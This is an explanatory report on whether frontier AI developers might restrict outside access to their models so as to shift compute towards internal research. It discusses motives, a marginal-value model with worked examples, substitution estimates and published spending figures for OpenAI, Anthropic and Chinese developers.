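# Whether frontier AI developers will withdraw outside access to their models to free compute for internal AI research

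## Selling access to a model and using it in-house

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer can sell access to its models or use them for its own projects. Most do both, and both draw on the same supply of compute, meaning the chips and chip time needed to train and run AI models. As models get better at AI research, an hour of chip time may earn the developer more when used for its own research than when sold to a customer, which would give the developer a reason to sell less. This would affect, among others, the governments, nonprofits, forecasters and academics who depend on models they do not own (the "outside users" from here on).

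### How developers sell a model

Customers buy inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. The model usually stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the developer can withdraw access. Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the parameters. Anyone with enough compute can run these models, and nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

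Businesses mostly buy access through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. They pay by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-4*, released in March 2023, lists a price of 3 cents per thousand tokens sent in and 6 cents per thousand tokens sent back, so a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer cost 12 cents. Each request occupies chips for a short time, so a price per token is roughly a price for chip time.

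InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, describes three ways the company sells access: the API, which has no minimum commitment and brings in the most revenue; fixed-rate contracts that reserve capacity for large customers; and consumer subscriptions, which start at $20 a month. According to Sacra, a research firm, customers can also reach Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sales through these cloud partners slightly inflate Anthropic's revenue figures because, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic books the full amount the customer pays, including the part the cloud company keeps.

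Anthropic owes billions for compute, but its customers can leave when they like. Kahn (2026) points out this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which discusses the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. If sales fell, Anthropic would still be paying for the chips, and research would be the obvious use for them. A developer's compute can thus shift towards research without the developer withdrawing anyone's access.

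### What the same chips do in-house

Answering an employee's question uses the chips in the same way as answering a paying customer's, but brings in no payment. Employees often use models for more varied work than chat. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this work with staff from frontier developers, officials and academics. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report from the workshop in *When AI Builds AI* that developers use their models to write code, filter training data and grade the output of other models. One employee had used in-house tools to generate about a thousand training environments, which are simulated tasks used to train a later model.

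Uplift is how many times faster a given kind of work goes with AI than without it. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its security engineers, who used to spend 10 to 15 minutes scanning code by hand, now resolve problems three times as quickly. That is an uplift of three on one task. It is weak evidence of the uplift in research as a whole, because Anthropic sells the tool and the same workshop report mentions a study in which AI assistance slowed programmers down.

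How much compute in-house use takes depends on how much of the work people hand over to the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a range from light help with someone's queries, through outsourcing part of a project, to a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions about a whole project. A virtual worker doing research uses compute both for the inference that produces its plans and code and for the experiments it launches. Both count as research compute, as do training runs and data generation.

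Agents aren't limited, as human staff are, by how many questions they can type in a day. Stix and colleagues picture a developer going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and in-house demand on that scale could absorb any number of chips. Research is already the larger use of compute at Anthropic. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to an estimate reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

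### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment, in the plain sense, is a company's use of its own model for real work. Writers disagree about whether the term still applies once outsiders can use the model too. Stix and colleagues think it doesn't. They define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", which suits their purpose, since they are worried about a powerful system that nobody outside can examine.

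Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model as any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. Their list of such tasks includes AI research and engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. They object to limiting the term to models used "exclusively" inside the company, which they would rather call "unreleased models". They accept that unreleased models bring their own dangers, for instance that outsiders cannot judge what a thief could do with one, but point out that most oversight questions are the same whether or not a model is also on sale.

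The two definitions classify OpenAI's in-house use of GPT-4 differently. OpenAI used the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate the output of AI systems. By Apollo's definition, all of this was internal deployment until GPT-4 was released and none of it was afterwards, though OpenAI presumably kept using the model in-house. By the definition of Charnock and colleagues, the sales work probably never counted, while the evaluation work counted both before and after the release.

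The plain sense of "internal deployment" works best for a question about compute, because an agent that spends a week on experiments uses the same chips whether or not customers can buy access to its model. Under the "exclusively" definition, a developer could devote nearly all its compute to research and still have no internal deployment, as long as customers could also use every model.

### Four kinds of restriction

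"Withdrawing access" can refer to several things a developer might do. The most drastic is never to release a model. Stix and colleagues note that Meta kept TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests for Instagram and Facebook, for its own use. They also expect that Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligent system, will not release anything it builds before then.

Releasing a model late is much more common. The time between a model's first internal use and its public release is called the deployment lag, and it can be long without anyone outside the company suspecting it. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

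A developer can also use high prices, usage caps, speed limits or waiting lists to ration a model that is already on sale, or it can bar certain uses or users. All of these widen the access gap, the difference between what a developer's staff and outside users can do with its models. Barring a use widens the gap because developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for research, which comply with requests that the public version refuses.

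Within a year, OpenAI released GPT-4 late, rationed access to it and barred some uses. Stix and colleagues write that the model was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, but OpenAI's launch page mentions in-house use without giving dates for it. The six months mentioned there were spent aligning the model, which means training it to be accurate and to stay within set limits. At release, businesses had to join a waiting list for the API, and those admitted could process 40,000 tokens a minute by default. Paying ChatGPT subscribers had a usage cap because OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained". OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help making dangerous chemicals.

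### Four motives

A developer may restrict access for several reasons, whatever method it uses. It may be short of compute and want the chips for something else. It may want to stay ahead of its rivals. Stix and colleagues reason that if the first company to reach human-level AI takes the whole market, it makes sense to "throttle competitors' access" to strong models and to keep quiet about having them. The developer may also think the model is unsafe to release, at least for now. Or a government may order it to hold a model back or limit who can use it.

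Only the first motive bears on whether developers will withdraw access in order to free compute for research. The other three matter because they can produce the same restriction, and someone on a waiting list cannot tell from that alone which motive is behind it. Stix and colleagues cite both of the first two. They expect revenue from selling access to "quickly pale" beside what a developer could gain by using its best systems internally, and they add the advantage over competitors as a further reason. But a high return on in-house research is a reason to sell less only while chips are short. With chips to spare, a developer would do the research and sell access too. The wish to keep rivals away from a model does not depend on a chip shortage, so building more data centres would not remove it.

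The pattern of restrictions offers some clues to a developer's motive. A developer that is short of chips is likely to restrict its heaviest users first, whatever they are working on, and relax the limits when new capacity arrives. Limits motivated by safety are likely to cover particular subjects, such as hacking or biology, and apply to light and heavy users alike. Neither clue is conclusive, and several of the restrictions of 2026 had more than one plausible motive.

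In 2025 OpenAI held back an experimental reasoning model, an early case in which the motive is unclear. That July the model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Three former medallists marked each proof and awarded 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, announced at the same time that OpenAI would release nothing with that level of mathematical ability "for several months", in a thread that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog. GPT-5 came out in early August without that ability. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, took this as one instance of a growing pattern in which companies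 hold back systems well ahead of anything on sale.

It is difficult to measure from outside how far OpenAI's unreleased model was ahead of GPT-5, but Google's results give some idea. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Google's researchers had experts grade proofs on 30 advanced Olympiad-style problems. GPT-5 scored 20.0% and Google's gold-medal model scored 65.7%. OpenAI's unreleased model might have done better or worse than Google's.

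The gap seems to have closed within about half a year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that by January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro, a model sold to the public, had produced proofs of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These were easy for open problems, and at least one turned out to have been an exam question in China in 2012, so they are not quite the same test as an Olympiad.

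The OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek gave a reason for the delay that fits none of the four motives. In The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*, he explains that public releases "have high requirements for level of polish" and that the system was still under development. The model may also have been expensive to run, since OpenAI credited the result partly to greater use of compute. But nobody at OpenAI gave that as the reason for waiting, and a delay of a few months is normal for product work.

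### Why withholding a model need not free compute

Keeping a new model in-house doesn't free chips for research if the developer continues to serve customers with its existing model. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 of them to serve customers with its current model. If it finishes a better model and keeps it in-house, customers continue to use the current one on the same 40,000 chips, and research still has 60,000.

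What withholding can do is head off a new claim on the chips. If the better model needs twice as many chips for the same amount of text, and all the customers move over to it without changing how much they use, serving them will take 80,000 chips and leave research with 20,000. Keeping the model in-house avoids that loss. The sum can also come out the other way. New models are sometimes cheaper to run than the ones they replace, and if this one needed half as many chips, releasing it would cut the cost of serving customers to 20,000 chips and hand the other 20,000 to research. (In practice customers would probably use more of a better model, which eats into the saving.)

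OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 fits this. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, in the middle of the six months it spent aligning GPT-4, and ran it on the older GPT-3.5. The compute OpenAI needed to serve the public almost certainly rose while its best model was still internal. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI kept selling GPT-3.5 through the same API.

A developer can free chips that are serving customers by lowering usage caps, raising prices until people use less, or closing a service. It can also let its products fall so far behind that customers leave, but this is slow and may be irreversible. Lowering caps is the quickest option, though customers with reserved-capacity contracts have paid for guaranteed throughput. If the developer stops selling through a cloud partner, its researchers can use the chips in that partner's data centre only if its contract with the partner allows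 it.

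## When compute is worth more in research than sold to customers

A developer loses sales when it lowers usage caps or closes a service, so it needs a reason to want the chips back. The usual argument is that the chips would be worth more in research. That depends on how much one more chip would add to research compared with serving customers, rather than on which activity is worth more in total. Research might be worth ten times as much as sales overall, yet one more research chip would add almost nothing if the researchers had already run every experiment they thought worthwhile.

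### The choice at the margin

Let C be the developer's total compute, measured in units of, say, a thousand chips for a year. The developer sells x units to customers as inference and keeps the other C − x for research. S(x) is the value of the sales to the developer, and R(C − x) is the value of the research. Research takes time to produce revenue, so R includes the profits the developer expects from future models, discounted to today. S and R both rise with compute, but each added unit adds less than the one before, because a sensible developer serves its best-paying customers and runs its most promising experiments first.

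The developer does best where one more unit would add the same in either use:

S′(x) = R′(C − x)

S′ and R′ are the value that one more unit of compute would add to sales and to research. If R′ is greater than S′, the developer gains by moving compute from sales to research until the two are equal.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and sells x of them. Sales are worth 10√x and research is worth a√(100 − x), where a measures the productivity of research compute. One more unit sold adds 5/√x, and one more unit of research adds a/(2√(100 − x)). Total value is highest when these are equal, which gives x = 10,000/(100 + a²). The developer sells 50 units when a = 10, 20 when a = 20, and 10 when a = 30. Raising a from 10 to 30 therefore cuts customers' supply by four-fifths, even though their demand has not changed.

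Closing the service altogether would be a mistake here. With a = 20, sales and research together are worth 224 if the developer sells 20 units, 212 if it keeps selling 50, and 200 if it sells none. This is partly because the square root makes the first few units sold very valuable in the model. Real customers have a limit to what they will pay, and if the last unit of compute used for research is worth more than any customer would pay for it, the developer should stop selling.

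The example uses square roots only to keep the arithmetic simple. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that research has logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of compute adds the same amount. Going from 50% of compute to 70% multiplies the research budget by only 1.4, so each extra dollar is worth much less. Amodei concluded that a developer will spend neither 5% nor 95% of its compute on research. With logarithmic returns to research, the developer in the example still cuts sales, but by less. If it again starts out selling 50 units, doubling the value of research reduces sales to about 27 units instead of 20.

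The split depends on how a compares with the value of sales. If sales also become twice as valuable (20√x), the developer with a = 20 goes back to selling 50 units. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, was interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in August 2026 for *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He predicts that developers will give customers a shrinking share of their compute even as revenue per megawatt climbs from $30–40 million to $60–70 million. In the terms of the example, he expects a to grow faster than the value of sales.

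Dwarkesh Patel raised the objection an investor would make. At $100 billion of revenue per gigawatt, a developer with 20 gigawatts that moved a tenth of its compute from customers to training would give up $200 billion. Dylan Patel replied that boards will prefer to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) because it is "way more profitable". But investors would be asking the board to show that AGI is more profitable, and Dylan Patel concedes that developers are not doing the calculation.

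Customers may also be unable to use all the compute on offer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the service customers receive as e^(μF) × min(i, ī) × K, where K is the installed compute, i is the share set aside for customers, ī is the largest share they can use, and e^(μF) is the quality of the model. Once i reaches ī, another chip for customers adds no service, so the developer can expand its research without turning anyone away. Because quality multiplies the rest of the formula, research that improves the model also makes each chip that later serves customers more valuable.

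### Where the argument comes from

People were making versions of this argument by January 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern argued that much of the point of a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1 was to generate training data for its successor, which would learn from every problem the model solved. Gwern also asked why a developer would use compute to serve customers at all when it could keep training and later sell a distilled model, which is a small, cheap model trained to imitate a large one.

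In *All of Parker_Whitfill's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts, the economist Parker Whitfill doubted that AI-driven research would give anyone a lasting lead. He argued that if OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a rival could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and overtake OpenAI without having paid for the earlier steps. A commenter, JoshYou, replied that developers could keep their best models in-house, or limit how much outsiders could run them "if running AI researchers to do R&D is compute-intensive". Another, calebp, thought developers would more likely release "significantly less capable" models and keep the best for themselves.

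*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that the share of the leading developer's compute serving customers will fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% by the last quarter of 2027, while the share used for research experiments will rise from 4% to 35%. Dean calls the split a best guess. The total compute serving customers still grows in this forecast, from the equivalent of 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to about 2 million. Customers might not have the best model, however, because Dean expects developers to delay releases in 2027 to use the models themselves.

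Other arguments for keeping a model in-house are about competition. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* treats a strong model as a competitive advantage whose total value falls as more companies gain access to it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, suggests that a developer with a narrow lead could keep its best model and use it to build products that nobody else can match. The newsletter grants that this would probably "demolish" API revenue, and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disavowed the idea that same week. A developer that did this would still use the same chips to serve customers, through its own products.

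### Renting more compute

The result depends on the example's assumption that the developer's compute is fixed at 100 units. With a = 10, the last unit is worth about 0.71 in either use. Suppose the developer can rent as much more compute as it likes at that price. When a rises to 20, it rents until one more unit of research is worth only 0.71, which takes research from 50 units to 200. Sales stay at 50 because the compute used to serve customers still costs 0.71 per unit.

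| Productivity of research (a) | Sold, with 100 units in total | Research, with 100 units in total | Worth of the last unit | Sold, renting at 0.71 | Research, renting at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.71 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 1.12 | 50 | 200 |
| 30 | 10 | 90 | 1.58 | 50 | 450 |

If a developer can rent as much compute as it wants at the current price, how much it sells to customers depends on that price, not on the value of its research. It will take chips from customers for research only if it can't get enough new ones at that price.

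Developers often can't add compute in the short run. Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune (2026), so a developer whose research suddenly becomes more productive has to work for a while with the compute it ordered earlier. Amodei describes the same problem from the sales side. He says a developer sets its total compute first, and demand then determines how much is left for research. If the developer underestimates demand, he says, it ends up "very profitable" but with no compute for research.

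The price of compute can also rise if research becomes more productive at every developer at once, because they will all bid for the same chips. At a rental price of 1 instead of 0.71, the developer with a = 20 would use 100 units for research and sell 25. Its customers would lose half their supply even though the developer could rent as much compute as it wanted.

Dylan Patel's figures suggest that developers can't get all the compute they want at the usual price. Compute normally costs $10–15 million a year per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from customers. That comparison exaggerates the shortage, since $50 million is an average and the last megawatt earns less. (In the example with a = 10, the average unit sold brings in 1.41 and the last one adds 0.71.) SpaceX's sales of compute to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt are better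 evidence, because the buyers must have expected an extra megawatt to be worth at least that much.

SpaceX could charge so much because its data centres were already running. Most builders must sign up a customer before they can borrow, and Patel expects most compute to keep selling for under $20 million per megawatt until at least the end of 2027. The premium for compute that is ready now seems to reflect a short-term shortage.

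Limits on borrowing can have the same effect. In the example with a = 20, renting 250 units at 0.71 costs 177 and selling 50 of them brings in 71, so someone has to finance the other 106 until the research pays off. If lenders will finance only 100 units, the developer is back to a fixed total and sells 20. Amodei gave the risk of a late payoff as a reason for not buying more compute, since a developer that bought trillions of dollars' worth for a breakthrough in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the breakthrough came in mid-2028.

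This works only if the lenders don't mind the lost sales. A developer that paid for compute entirely out of its sales would get 50 units of research by selling 50 units of compute, but only 43 by selling 20, so tight credit would give it a reason to keep selling.

### What raises and lowers the value of research compute

AI agents are the main reason to expect a to rise, since they let a developer turn chips into research labour. A lead that compounds would raise it further, because better models would speed up the work on their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, an elasticity being the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

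(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. Using existing data for the other terms, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable models are, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, though they think it has been rising.

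The 9% comes from the uplift that engineers report, so it could easily be too high or too low. If it is about right, research compute is worth more than it would be without the feedback, but a developer can't yet count on its lead to grow without adding more compute, which sales help to pay for. Whitfill's objection also applies here, because a lead won't compound for long if rivals can buy the same model. Another commenter on that page, MichaelDickens, pointed out that rivals might also steal it.

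Diminishing returns, however, reduce the value of using compute for research. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, further advances have taken more and more research effort. AI may also help with only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling until someone improves the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

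Research may also be limited by things that chips can't supply. If AI agents lack a good researcher's judgement about which ideas to pursue, people would have to choose for them, and running more agents would just leave more of them waiting for those choices. High-quality data might also run short. Then moving chips from customers to research would do little for research, and the developer might as well keep selling access.

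### Whether AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments

Experiments are a different kind of bottleneck because they need compute. Economists ask how easily research labour can substitute for experiments. A clever researcher might get the same result from fewer or smaller experiments, or every good idea might eventually need a large test.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the main published estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. The estimates are based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads a developer to use 2% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is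 below 1, where complements means that each is of limited use without more of the other. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers without running more experiments would produce no additional progress.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured research compute by raw processing power, which makes labour and compute easy substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead used the number of experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its largest models. The results differ because processing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment on that scale became more expensive.

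Whitfill later revised the higher figure. Better algorithms let the same chips do more, so the effective price of compute had fallen faster than the paper assumed. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 for complements. The correction cancels out in the estimate based on large experiments, so that estimate doesn't change.

All of these numbers are weak evidence. The paper has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in the same year. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates as long as the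 true ratio was constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed a lot, the estimate based on large experiments "could be badly wrong". Both also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. A low σ makes that unlikely, but customers could still lose access. If agents produce more ideas than the developer can test, running more agents is worth little, but compute for experiments becomes very valuable, and chips that now serve customers could supply it. In Dean's forecast, for example, agents doing research take only about 6% of the leading developer's compute throughout 2027, because running more of them would leave too little for experiments. Most of the growth in research compute goes to the experiments themselves. A developer therefore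 has a reason to take chips from customers if its research is short of compute, but not if it is short of good judgement or data.

Theorists have done little to connect these questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human labour in research. It acknowledges that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but leaves the division of compute among its uses to future work. Data from developers would help more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how much compute developers use for internal inference, external deployment and each stage of research, which they probably already record to control costs. If internal inference grew faster than external deployment, that would suggest AI was taking over more of the research, whereas growth in both might only mean that the company was getting bigger.

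### Raising prices or selling a smaller model

A developer that wants chips back can raise its prices. In the example, cutting sales from 50 units to 20 requires raising the price per unit by 58%, from 1.41 to 2.24. Revenue falls from 71 to 45. If the developer kept the old price and used caps or closures to cut usage to 20 units, revenue would fall to 28. Both methods free 30 units for research, but the price rise reduces revenue by 26, while caps or closures reduce it by 42. The higher price also leaves the remaining chips with the customers who value them most.

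A developer can't always raise prices quickly. It has to wait for fixed-rate contracts to expire, and a tighter usage cap is often the only practical way to charge subscribers more per unit of compute. When it can raise prices, the increase may not look like a withdrawal of access, because revenue per chip rises and anyone who can pay can still use the service. But a nonprofit that can't afford the new price still loses access to the model.

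Delaying a new model's release is a particularly expensive way to free compute. Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that developers earn their margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. Ball was writing about government-imposed delays, but a developer that delayed a release to save compute would lose the same sales. It would usually do better to release the model at a very high price. Dylan Patel describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, which uses the "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-5.6 internally and has sold it to the trading firm Jane Street under an exclusive contract.

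Selling a distilled model is another way to free chips. If the small model needs a fifth as many chips to produce the same amount of text, the 20 units left for customers when a = 20 will produce as much as 100 units running the larger model, twice what customers had to begin with. A factor of five is realistic. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than larger ones and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the saving may be smaller in real work.

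The small model also produces more text per chip, which strengthens the case for selling. If customers paid as much for its text as they had for the large model's, the developer with a = 20 would want to sell 56 units instead of 20. They would probably pay less, so the developer would want to sell fewer than 56. Even so, it could do more research and still offer customers more text than before, if they accepted a weaker model than the one its researchers used.

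## How developers have divided their compute so far

If research is becoming a better use of chips than selling access to models, developers' spending may already reflect that. Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders mostly estimate the split from press reports and partial disclosures.

### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the company's total cloud compute spending that year as $6.8 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for inference. On these rounded figures, research took about 71% of the total.

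Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic on reports in The Information, a technology news site, that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so those costs were $2.7 billion. If all of that was inference and the whole $4.1 billion was research compute, research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending.

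Either assumption could be wrong, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative". If a tenth of the $2.7 billion was spent on something other than chips, such as customer support, the research share would be 63%.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $8 billion | $8 billion | about half |
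| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | over $5.9 billion | under $3.0 billion | over 67% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's 71% and Anthropic's 60% are from different years, so the drop between them doesn't show that developers were moving compute towards customers. OpenAI may have put a larger share of its compute into research than Anthropic did. OpenAI's research share fell to about half in 2025 (about $8 billion of $16.3 billion). Anthropic's seems to have risen in the first half of 2026, based on an estimate reported by Downing that less than a third of its compute spending went on serving customers. But a rise from 60% to a little over 67% is small enough that differences in method could explain it.

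Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have cut the compute it gives customers. OpenAI's research spending grew by 60% in 2025, while its inference spending roughly quadrupled. Anthropic spent up to $3.0 billion on compute for customers in six months of 2026, compared with $2.7 billion in all of 2025. Dean forecast that customers' share of compute at the leading developer would fall steadily from 33% in 2024, but at OpenAI it rose in the first year.

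The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong, so their figures are firmer. A developer can have a high research share because it has few customers to serve, rather than because it is withdrawing access. Z.ai, for example, put 95% of its compute spending into research in a half-year when its revenue was only $27 million.

### What the research compute is for

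Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $500 million, or 9.6% of its research compute, on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. To get these figures, Denain and Wu took the companies' reported research spending and compared it with the cost of training the models they released, allowing a lag of one quarter because a developer pays for training before the release. They calculated each model's cost as:

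cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a run takes 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, it needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The figures for utilisation and price could each be off by a factor of up to about 1.5, and for some models the number of operations is also a guess. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

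These figures are shares of spending. Experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

Experiments and data generation can run continuously, and they can use odd amounts of capacity because many experiments are small. A developer with more experiments planned than it can run could therefore use almost any chips it took from customers, even when it had no new model in training. If final training runs took most of the research compute instead, the developer would need extra chips only in bursts and could use them to serve customers between runs.

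### Growth up to late 2026

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it was equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The estimates are based on the data-centre power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, which was 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts respectively. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

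Anthropic's compute probably grew faster in 2025, from the equivalent of about 209,000 H100s to 1.19 million, though Epoch AI thinks the second figure could be anywhere from 840,000 to 1.7 million. Company accounts are available for 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for the share sale, appeared on October 26, and an amendment with third-quarter results followed a week later.

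In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, according to calculations from its S-1 filing in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026). That comes to about $0.9 billion. The bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It then rose by 77% in a single quarter, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), which brings it to about $9.9 billion. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts the same bill at 58% of revenue.

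There seems to be no estimate of how Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter divides between research and serving customers. In the first half of the year, serving customers cost Anthropic at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost at most $3.1 billion in the third quarter, when revenue was $17.0 billion, and research would have taken at least 69% of the compute bill. But the rate may well have risen, because Anthropic lowered some prices and paid more for some of its chips.

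The dearer chips make the jump in spending hard to read. Anthropic's amendment, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, includes $5.0 billion of compute that it rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Suppose the short-term compute cost twice as much, and that Anthropic had none of it in the second quarter. The $5.0 billion then bought only what $2.5 billion would have bought under a long contract, and the total was equivalent to $7.4 billion. That's 32% more than in the second quarter, while revenue rose by 47%. The bill grew faster than revenue, but the number of chips may have grown more slowly. (If Anthropic was already renting some short-term compute in the second quarter, the number of chips rose by more than 32%.)

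The same problem affects Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, which the company publishes as "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives this ratio as 2.08 for the second quarter. It fell to about 1.7 in the third. The ratio would fall if a developer moved chips from customers to research, but also if it paid more for the same chips. At the long-contract price in the example, Anthropic's ratio would have risen to about 2.3.

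### How much compute a developer can move

Cloud companies own almost all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but the developers rent most of this capacity and decide what to run on it. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different clouds and different makes of chip. This software should also make it easier to switch capacity from customers to research. Anthropic has also begun leasing equipment for its own data centres.

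Anthropic may be unable to reassign the chips that serve customers who buy through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, even though it pays for them. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It started from the $360 million that Anthropic paid the cloud companies as their share of these sales. The companies reportedly keep about half of the gross margin, which implies sales of roughly $1 billion.

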